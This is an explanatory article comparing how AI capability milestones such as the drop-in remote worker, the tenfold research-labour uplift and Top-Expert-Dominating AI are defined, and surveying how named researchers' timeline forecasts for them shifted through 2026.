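# Expert forecasts of when AI will do remote work, multiply research productivity and surpass people at computer-based work

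## The milestones and how forecasts of them are stated

Artificial intelligence (AI) timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Many recent forecasts concern three thresholds: AI that a company can hire like a remote employee, AI that makes the staff of an AI company ten times as productive, and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all work done on a computer. Forecasters treat AI research as a separate threshold because AI that is good at building AI could speed up the development of its successors and so bring the other thresholds closer.

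Older forecasts mostly concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed meaning. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has collected several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, the lowest of which already included ChatGPT, so on that scale some form of AGI exists. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, about panellists who expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, but also to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When Cotra pressed them on the tension, they backed away from that definition and suggested that AGI had more or less arrived. Because of such confusion, several researchers have dropped the term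 or tied it to a stricter test.

### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the drop-in remote worker in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner compared the chatbots of the time to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not yet read the company's documents or met the team. In Aschenbrenner's view, a chatbot would need three additional abilities to become a colleague. First, it would have to absorb the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, which Aschenbrenner called onboarding. Second, it would have to work for long stretches. Aschenbrenner estimated that models at the time could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, whereas several months of work would take millions.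 Third, it would have to use a computer as a person does, joining calls, messaging colleagues and working in the company's software. Such a system could complete a big project on its own, working for the equivalent of weeks.

Aschenbrenner's description gives no test for when the milestone has been met, and it allows a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the AI can fill one ordinary remote post. On the strong reading, it can automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely, which Aschenbrenner also expected of the systems of 2027. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) turns the passage into a forecasting question by quoting it and adding a deadline, the end of 2027. It counts a system that a company uses only internally, but does not specify how reliable the worker must be or how many kinds of job it must cover.

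### Milestones inside AI companies

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, offered a more exact measure in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). AI gives a company a labour uplift of ten if it helps the company make more powerful AI as much as having every employee work ten times faster would. Several conditions pin this down:

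- The comparison is with employees who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.
- The company may spend as much on running AI assistants as it spends on salaries.
- Staff have had a reasonable time, for example six months, to fit the AI into their work.
- Research on hardware does not count.

The measure covers only labour. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a tenfold labour uplift does not make AI improve ten times as fast.

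Greenblatt has also described the milestone as AI making up 90% of the useful workforce, adjusted for quality. The two wordings are equivalent if human and AI work simply add up, because when people do a tenth of the work, the whole workforce produces ten times what they would alone. A reader doubted that they were equivalent, and Greenblatt settled on the wording about speed. The milestone was to be judged by comments from credible people inside the companies, which leaves outsiders with little to check.

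A commenter on Greenblatt's definition raised a harder problem. Companies already use older models to generate training data and grade the answers of newer ones. If the newest models could not be built without that help, the older models might already count as a large labour uplift, which Greenblatt plainly did not mean. Greenblatt replied that only work which employees would otherwise do, or typically do, should count, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The commenter then pointed to the opposite risk, that the measure would miss an AI that was mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress accelerated sharply anyway.

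The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by AI's ability to replace staff. The first was the superhuman coder, for which Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) required that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The project later switched to the Automated Coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement, so its older and newer forecasts refer to different milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an AI company has reached this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Eli Lifland's median estimate in 2025 was that going from human-level cost and speed to the thirtyfold requirement would take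 about seven months at the 2024 rate of progress, with a range from one month to four years.

The layoff test compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. A company could pass it and keep every engineer, because people and AI together may still do better than AI alone. The project also uses the phrase "full automation of coding", which suggests a stronger condition.

An Automated Coder can carry out experiments but need not be good at choosing them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the skill of picking which ideas and experiments to pursue "research taste". A Superhuman AI Researcher must qualify as an Automated Coder and match the research taste of a team whose members are all as skilled as the company's top researcher. It may use 1% of the company's computing power to do so.

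### Milestones for computer-based work in general

Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. In introducing the term, Greenblatt also required the AI to be at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. Greenblatt had first required it to cost half as much, but realized that a test based on market prices might never give a clear result. Once AI outdoes experts, wages should fall and the price of computing power should rise until employers hardly care whether they hire experts or buy computing power.

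The AI Futures Project kept the name but changed the test. If the AI were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not automate them all at once, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

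Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with every tool a person has when working remotely and the ability to carry out tasks lasting weeks. Millions of copies could run at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025) derives three tests from this description: the AI can automate AI research almost completely; it can do the remote part of scientific research for any given company in most relevant fields; and it can do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of that work in America. These are Redwood's inferences, which Anthropic has not endorsed.

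The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and top human performance can be well above that of a 90th-percentile professional.

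### Which milestone is harder

The table runs roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | Human standard | Limit on cost, speed or computing power | Where it must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker (weak reading) | A competent remote employee | None given | Not specified |
| Tenfold labour milestone | The company's own staff, working ten times faster | Spending on AI equal to salaries | Inside an AI company |
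| Automated Coder | The company's whole coding staff, without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | Inside an AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A team made up of equals of the top researcher | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding | Inside an AI company |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professionals, on 90% of tasks | At most five times the labour cost | On sale |
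| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Differs by author | Anywhere |
| Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners, in most fields | Millions of copies, 10 to 100 times human speed | Anywhere |

Parts of this order are open to dispute. The drop-in remote worker belongs near the bottom of the table on the strong reading. Greenblatt expected AI able to do virtually all remote jobs about a year and a half after the tenfold labour milestone.

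The tenfold labour milestone and the Automated Coder could arrive in either order. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo associates the Automated Coder with a coding uplift of about 20, meaning that coding goes twenty times as fast. The labour uplift can be much smaller. If coding took up half of the staff's time and nothing else sped up, even instant coding would only double their output. An Automated Coder could therefore come well before the tenfold labour milestone. But AI that helps with every part of research might multiply labour by ten while some engineers remain indispensable.

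Greenblatt thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is probably easier to achieve than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because the latter requires fixing every weakness AI has relative to people, including in vision. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

An AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without meeting the AI Futures Project's version of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and vice versa. An AI that did 90% of the tasks in every occupation but none of the rest could meet the institute's definition without fully automating any job. If an AI instead fully automated 95% of remote jobs and failed at the others, it would meet the project's definition but not the institute's, because of the remaining occupations.

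An exact threshold can make a forecast depend on details that matter little. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a question about when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Perhaps 1% of those jobs will stay with people for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. The answer would then depend on that last 1%, which has little to do with how much AI changes the world. Ord prefers to forecast when AI could reach a point such as doubling the global rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that people would argue for years over whether such a point had passed. Ord agreed that it was vague, but replied that a precise question only moves the problem, since someone must then forecast how the precise event relates to the one that matters. I think Ord's threshold is good enough for planning, but scoring forecasts requires a precise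 one.

### What a forecast consists of

A usable forecast specifies an event, any conditions, the date of issue and a probability distribution over when the event will happen. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are the dates for a 25% and a 75% chance. In January 2025, for example, Greenblatt put the 25th percentile for the tenfold labour milestone at January 2027 and the median at January 2030. In a later reply in the same thread, Greenblatt moved them to October 2027 and January 2031. Quoting either pair without its date of issue may present an outdated view as Greenblatt's current one.

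In forecasts of AI, the median is usually later than the mode, the single most likely year, because the forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates. *AI 2027* depicted a superhuman coder arriving in 2027, one of the most likely single years in the underlying models, but when it appeared in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. After the project published a new model that December, newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Independent* compared the old mode with a new figure based on the median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the project called this comparison wrong but admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The project also distinguishes its model's output from its forecasters' own views. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder,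 and Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data.

Some forecasts allow for the event never happening, or not happening within the period in question. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming this happens, and the median answers were 2039 for the 25th percentile, 2050 for the median and 2065 for the 75th percentile. The institute's headline figure is 2050, but these answers imply only a 40% chance by then (half of 80%). An overall chance of 50% corresponds to the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625), which falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, though only approximately, because this calculation combines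 medians from separate questions.

Other forecasts don't include a probability. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research notes that this wording suggests more than 50%, while other statements by the company and Amodei, which use words such as "could", sound closer to 25%. It settled on about 50% to judge the forecast, and at that probability a miss would be weak evidence against the forecaster.

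The conditions attached to a forecast can change its date by years. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains and no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies. The AI Futures Project was less clear about the conditions on its later forecasts. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. In August 2026 it announced that its future forecasts would be conditional on AI progress being as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely can agree with such a forecast and still expect the milestone much later.

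### Ability, release and adoption

An AI system can become able to do a job, go on sale, and replace workers at three different times. Forecasters often don't specify which of these events they are predicting. When 80,000 Hours asked about the automation of AI research, Greenblatt specified that the probability was for the capability existing, "not necessarily being used".

Companies have usually released AI systems soon after developing them. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for a gap of a little over a month between a company's internal and public models, with a range from about a week to six months. A company might hold a system back for longer, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the milestone had passed. Greenblatt expects that if progress is fast, even well-connected observers might learn of the tenfold labour milestone only about six months after it is reached.

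Adoption is much harder to time than capability. One reader of Greenblatt's forecast guessed that "a year or ten" would separate AI that could do most remote work from AI that does it, because managers switch only when they run out of reasons to delay. Aschenbrenner expected regulation and social choices to slow adoption in medicine and law, but thought drop-in AI workers would spread faster than earlier AI tools because companies would not have to rebuild their procedures around them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns of a similar gap inside AI companies, where tests of ability may not reflect how much research AI really automates. It proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

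Two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben, illustrate how much dates can differ because of definitions alone. They agree on the whole course of events, and for simplicity each expectation is a single date. Both use Greenblatt's first median and expect the tenfold labour milestone in January 2030. They expect a company to have AI capable of virtually all remote jobs a year and a half later, in July 2031, and the AI to go on sale a month or two after that. They think employers will then need another five years before AI does most remote work, in the late summer of 2036.

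Suppose someone asks Anna and Ben when AI will take over remote work. Anna takes this to mean when AI will be able to do the work, and answers 2031. Ben takes it to mean when AI will replace people in those jobs, and answers 2036. Ben would look like the sceptic in a newspaper, but he and Anna both expect a company to first have such an AI in July 2031. If the first version cost twenty times as much as an employee, a third forecaster using the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit would give a later date than Anna's. How much later would depend on how fast the price fell.

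## What named researchers have predicted

Researchers who study the same AI systems have predicted dates decades apart for the same milestone, and several have changed their own forecasts by years within months. The latest changes followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, so forecasts made before and after that date are based on different evidence.

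### Three forecasts of remote work from 2023

For *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue in 2023, Habryka brought together the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy; Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. They estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (roughly 2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063).

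Cotra and Kokotajlo started from the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train such an AI and when companies will have that much. It treats better algorithms as a reduction in the computing power required. Kokotajlo's estimate of that requirement was lower by a few factors of ten. Cotra thought that language models were still poor at learning new things from the text in front of them and failed too easily on odd or hostile inputs. Cotra considered both problems solvable, but only with larger models or more laborious engineering. Good products had also arrived about two years later than Cotra had expected. Kokotajlo conceded the delay, but attributed much of it to the difficulty of serving the general public and thought AI companies could use the same abilities internally much sooner.

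Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether AI would transform the world before chips ran short. At first, companies could expand quickly by buying chips already on the market, but within a few years they would have to wait for chipmakers to build more capacity. Kokotajlo thought the transformation would probably come before then, whereas Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards, when progress would be slower.

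Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about how useful an AI engineer would be. Kokotajlo, who worked on a team at OpenAI that made models more capable, guessed that the team could work about ten times as fast with a remote AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra expected the first systems that looked like engineers to help much less until companies had reorganised their work around them.

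Erdil gave the computing-power model only a 50% chance of capturing all or most of what matters. Erdil would roughly accept Cotra's forecast if the model was right, but otherwise saw no other clear route to such AI and would expect a much longer wait. This makes the median much later. Cotra's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2036, so Erdil's overall chance by then would be only about 25% if there were almost no chance of such AI by that year with the model wrong. Erdil also wanted to leave room for unforeseen problems. Kokotajlo objected that nobody halves the slope of a measured trend, such as the long-running improvement in computer chips, just because projects tend to overrun.

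All three said their timelines would shorten substantially if an AI trained on one genre of video game could then quickly learn another.

### Greenblatt's forecasts from January 2025 to April 2026

In January 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of reaching the tenfold labour milestone by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. These dates were close to those of colleagues such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Beth Barnes of METR. At the time, Greenblatt guessed that AI made work at most leading companies only 5% to 20% faster, though possibly up to twice as fast at OpenAI.

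Greenblatt's later forecasts mostly concern a harder milestone, the full automation of AI research. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave this a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered the figures to 15% and 45%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in training might produce a leap in 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than usual. At the pace Greenblatt then expected, AI would need another four years to complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. Automating all research engineering would take roughly two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another three to eighteen months. Together, these steps would end between late 2031 and early 2033.

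Kokotajlo looked at the same data and disagreed with Greenblatt about the first two steps. Greenblatt saw a 10% to 15% chance that the length of tasks AI can do would double twice as fast as expected because each doubling became easier than the last. Kokotajlo put this chance at about 35%, and expected less time to pass between AI doing month-long tasks and AI automating engineering.

By April 2026, Greenblatt had raised the estimated probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, this was partly because several models in a row had performed better than Greenblatt expected, beginning with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2. Greenblatt also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.

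Greenblatt was most surprised by how well AI did on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. On such a task, an AI can write a set of tests and then revise its program for days until it passes them. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a failed test exposes it. When tasks of this kind needed few new ideas, Greenblatt had expected AI to manage ones about four times as long as those in METR's collection, but it managed ones around twenty times as long.

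Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of work, with little help beyond an hour or two of written guidance at the start. The code was poor, and the AI tended to stop too early, but it kept making progress when told to continue. It did much worse on a hard AI research task, which was to improve something that experts had already optimised well. There it made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

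This weakness in research taste is the main reason Greenblatt's probability stayed below 30%. Little of the work at AI companies is cheap to check. A researcher often needs an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works, and needs judgement to choose the experiment and interpret the result. Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the best experts at this. But much progress in AI comes from fairly unimaginative research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up considerably.

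A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* questioned whether the large projects showed an ability to do long tasks. The commenter argued that a big team of people could finish many of them even if each person stayed for only a few days, picked one failing test and fixed it. If a task's length is the time each of those people would need, AI might be managing tasks of a few days or a week, not months or years. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that AI that could match a big team whose members each had a week might already speed up AI research a lot.

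Greenblatt's figure also depends slightly on the definition. Cotra had proposed a milestone called parity, which AI reaches in a field when employers would be better off firing all the people in it than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and perhaps a 26% chance of full automation, which Greenblatt took to mean that firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%.

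Greenblatt's median forecast was early 2031 for parity in AI research and about three and a half years later for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. But Greenblatt expected a median gap of only 1.75 years between the two if parity came before 2035. These figures are compatible because each stage has a small chance of taking very long, which makes the median total time longer than the sum of the stages' medians. Subtracting one published median from another therefore overstates the gap the forecaster expects.

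Progress has since outpaced some of these forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated about two. Anthropic may already have reached the tenfold labour milestone. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on its report, estimated that doubling overall progress would require a labour uplift of perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve. If staff reports are enough to decide whether the milestone has been reached, as Greenblatt proposed, it arrived slightly before January 2027, the date by which Greenblatt had originally given it a 25% chance. But staff can misjudge their own speed, and Cotra called the estimate of ten very uncertain.

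### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still roughly held to its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In a critique that Redwood Research published later that autumn, Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true. He counted it as false if AI was clearly unable to automate AI research or other remote work by July 2027.

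Anthropic had named few early signs by which to judge its forecast. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025 and might write essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt judged that the first prediction had not come true, and he also disliked the measure. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it probably wrote most of their finished code. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) noted that Anthropic put the share of code written by AI at 80% in July 2026.

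Greenblatt therefore worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to identify what would have to happen first. The resulting schedule starts at roughly the level AI had reached by October 2025 and follows the *AI 2027* scenario from that point, but takes about 60% as long.

| Date | Speed of Anthropic's research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times normal | About 1.5 hours of an engineer's work, half the time |
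| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes a day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes many months' work |
| December 2026 | Much faster still | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given | All AI research |
| March 2027 | Not given | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected AI in December 2026 to be about where this schedule puts it in March 2026. Extrapolating METR's measurements suggested that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of about 16 hours with a 50% success rate and tasks of about 3 hours with an 80% success rate, but typical tasks inside an AI company are messier than METR's. Greenblatt expected that even if AI automated nearly all engineering, the last few skills would take a good deal of extra work.

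Anthropic's supporters could answer that AI would speed up its own development. Greenblatt thought this would come too late, because making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. A breakthrough could also push progress above the trend, but Greenblatt thought breakthroughs that large happened about once a decade. Greenblatt had more sympathy for the simpler argument that AI had gone from hardly being able to do software projects by itself to being fairly good at them in a year and a half, so another year and a half might be enough to automate engineering. Greenblatt accepted that the trend was too recent to rule this out. But even if AI did all engineering by the end of 2026, Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not.

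Greenblatt also said in advance how this forecast would change if, by June 2026, AI had tripled the speed of research engineers and was usually completing tasks several weeks long. The chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise to about 15%, and the median date for full automation of AI research would move earlier, to around mid-2029. Greenblatt's timelines would become radically shorter, according to a later post that Wiblin lists, if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made staff four times as productive.

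Anthropic may now be ahead of the schedule if judged only on speed. Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold speed-up in November is twice the figure in the September row, and it covers all research labour, which is harder to speed up than engineering. But the remaining steps are much larger. In documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already crossed. That threshold requires AI to double the pace of progress, which is much less than automating all AI research or outdoing Nobel Prize winners.

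### OpenAI's goal and Clark's forecast

OpenAI has named March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called the date an internal goal that the company plans around and said the company might be quite wrong about it. OpenAI gave no probability, so Greenblatt could not tell to what extent the date was a prediction rather than an ambition.

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, meaning an AI that could plausibly build its successor on its own. Clark did not expect this in 2026, but thought that a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

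Clark relied mainly on public tests of the separate skills that AI research requires. In one, AI has to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and the best score rose from about 22% in September 2024 to 96% in December 2025. Another measures how much AI can speed up the training of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the training 4 times as fast. Anthropic's models made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI was weaker at improving other models through further training, where it achieved about half as much as human researchers.

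These results mostly concern engineering, and Clark doubted that AI could yet come up with radical new ideas. A team that tried a Google model on around 700 open mathematical problems ended up with 13 solutions and considered only one of them interesting. But Clark argued that AI might not need radical new ideas, because most progress comes from making a working system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. An uncreative AI could do this too, though more slowly than one with ideas of its own.

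### How forecasts changed during 2026

The shift towards earlier dates began before METR's report. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin calls this a complete reversal, though Karpathy's later remarks concern programming and give no new date for agents in general. Wiblin shortened his own timelines by about a year in the first half of 2026.

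In the first quarter, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project reported a similar shift for Eli Lifland. By August, Kokotajlo's median for the harder milestone of a Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's report. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

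The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel began to expect faster progress at about the same time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term", and earlier in 2026 would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel still thinks today's models are limited by their inability to learn on the job, but now expects automated research to overcome this.

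Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was working on AI governance for the US government, wrote in March that one to four years was consistent with existing trends. In November, he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless companies slowed down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

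Other observers changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability of a little under 50% and argued that people who found METR's results surprising should have updated months earlier. In October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had agreed, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), that within a few years AI would be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs, but he expected this to make experiments easier without making the resulting models very different in kind.

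Erdil remains among the most cautious, but by a smaller margin than in 2023. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

The table collects the main forecasts in order of issue. Where a forecaster has given figures for several milestones, each has its own row.

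| Forecaster | Issued | Milestone | Median or probability | Condition | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Drop-in remote worker, strong reading | 2027 | None stated | Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the recent rate |
| Greenblatt | January 2025, revised later | Tenfold labour milestone | 25% by October 2027; median January 2031 | None stated | Only help with research counts, not AI-made training data |
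| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027; no probability | None stated | Research continues on its current course |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI agents that work | About ten years | None stated | Agents of the time were far from good enough |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, a goal and not a forecast | None stated | Progress goes as the company anticipates |
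| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by end of 2028 | No aggressive policy to slow AI | Research taste improves more slowly than coding |
| Cotra | Reported April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | None stated | Not given |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | Over 60% by end of 2028 | Scaling trends continue | AI research needs few radical ideas |
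| Cotra | 6 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, as a simple extrapolation | None stated | Acceleration builds on itself |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | METR's estimate is about right |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | As above | Automated research speeds up further progress |
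| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated | Automated research packs years of progress into one |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated | As on 10 November |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated | Unforeseen obstacles are likely (as argued in 2023) |
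| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated | As above |

### Comparing forecasts of the same milestone

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil expects full automation around 2040. When Patel asked both about the same event and deadline, Kokotajlo put the probability at over 50% and Erdil at about 20%. They agreed that both numbers are high enough to call for preparation now. Their medians can be far apart because Erdil spreads the remaining probability over many later years. Full automation may also be a harder milestone than AI that beats any expert, especially if it includes physical work.

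The forecasts from Patel (2030) and the AI Futures Project (2027) also differ by only a year or two when compared on the same milestone. The project's 2027 date is for AI that takes over AI research, which Patel expects within a couple of years and possibly within months. For AI that outperforms experts in every field, the project gives roughly even odds by the end of 2027, and Patel gives 2030 as the latest date.

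Clark's and Greenblatt's forecasts, by contrast, still differ after a change of definition. Within about a month of each other, both gave a probability that their milestone would be reached by the end of 2028, and Clark's was more than twice as high. Clark's milestone may be easier to reach, because an AI could meet it by building a successor unaided, even if it worked much more slowly than a company with human staff. Yet relaxing the definition from full automation to parity raised Greenblatt's probability only from about 26% to 30%. Most of the gap probably comes from their views of research taste. Clark thinks AI can improve itself without much of it, whereas Greenblatt expects the lack of it to hold back full automation.

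Before METR's report, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also both made forecasts for the end of 2028. In April, Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by then, and in August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher. The milestones are similar, but Kokotajlo's is slightly harder because the AI must beat the best human team in the world and not just the company's own staff. Their disagreement is therefore larger than the difference between the percentages. The four months between the forecasts may explain some of it.

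The 2023 forecasts of remote work have also moved closer together. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027, and the project's current forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs, is close to that. Erdil's median has moved from about 2063 to 2040, even though the newer forecast is for a milestone that is probably harder to reach. Cotra's has moved from 2036 for remote jobs to mid-2032 for a milestone that also requires AI to run the physical production behind it.

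Wiblin identifies four questions that people in the industry still disagree on and that agreeing on definitions would not settle. Nobody knows how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, whether current training methods can produce original insight and quick learning in unfamiliar situations, or how far training on tasks with checkable answers improves AI at messier work. The fourth question is how much replacing every researcher with AI would speed up progress if computing power limits experiments. The pace might only double, or it might rise twentyfold. Someone who expects the higher figure can accept Greenblatt's date for automated research and still expect AI to surpass experts in other fields years earlier than Greenblatt does.

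## Whether AI must learn on the job

Forecasts of when AI will do remote work depend heavily on whether that work requires online learning (also called continual learning), which means lasting improvement from experience on the job. Current models mostly lack this ability, so an AI may do a task well on the first day and no better six months later. If most remote jobs require such improvement, AI will not take them over until it can learn this way, however capable it becomes at single tasks.

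### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel argued this in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce the podcast. The tools tidied transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped write essays. These are short, text-only tasks, the kind language models should do best, but Patel rated the results five out of ten and still hired people.

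Patel thinks employees are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. His editors became very good by noticing what the audience liked and what he liked. A language model, by contrast, starts each session from the same point. It can improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model the new version, its next suggestions were better, but it lost that understanding when the session ended.

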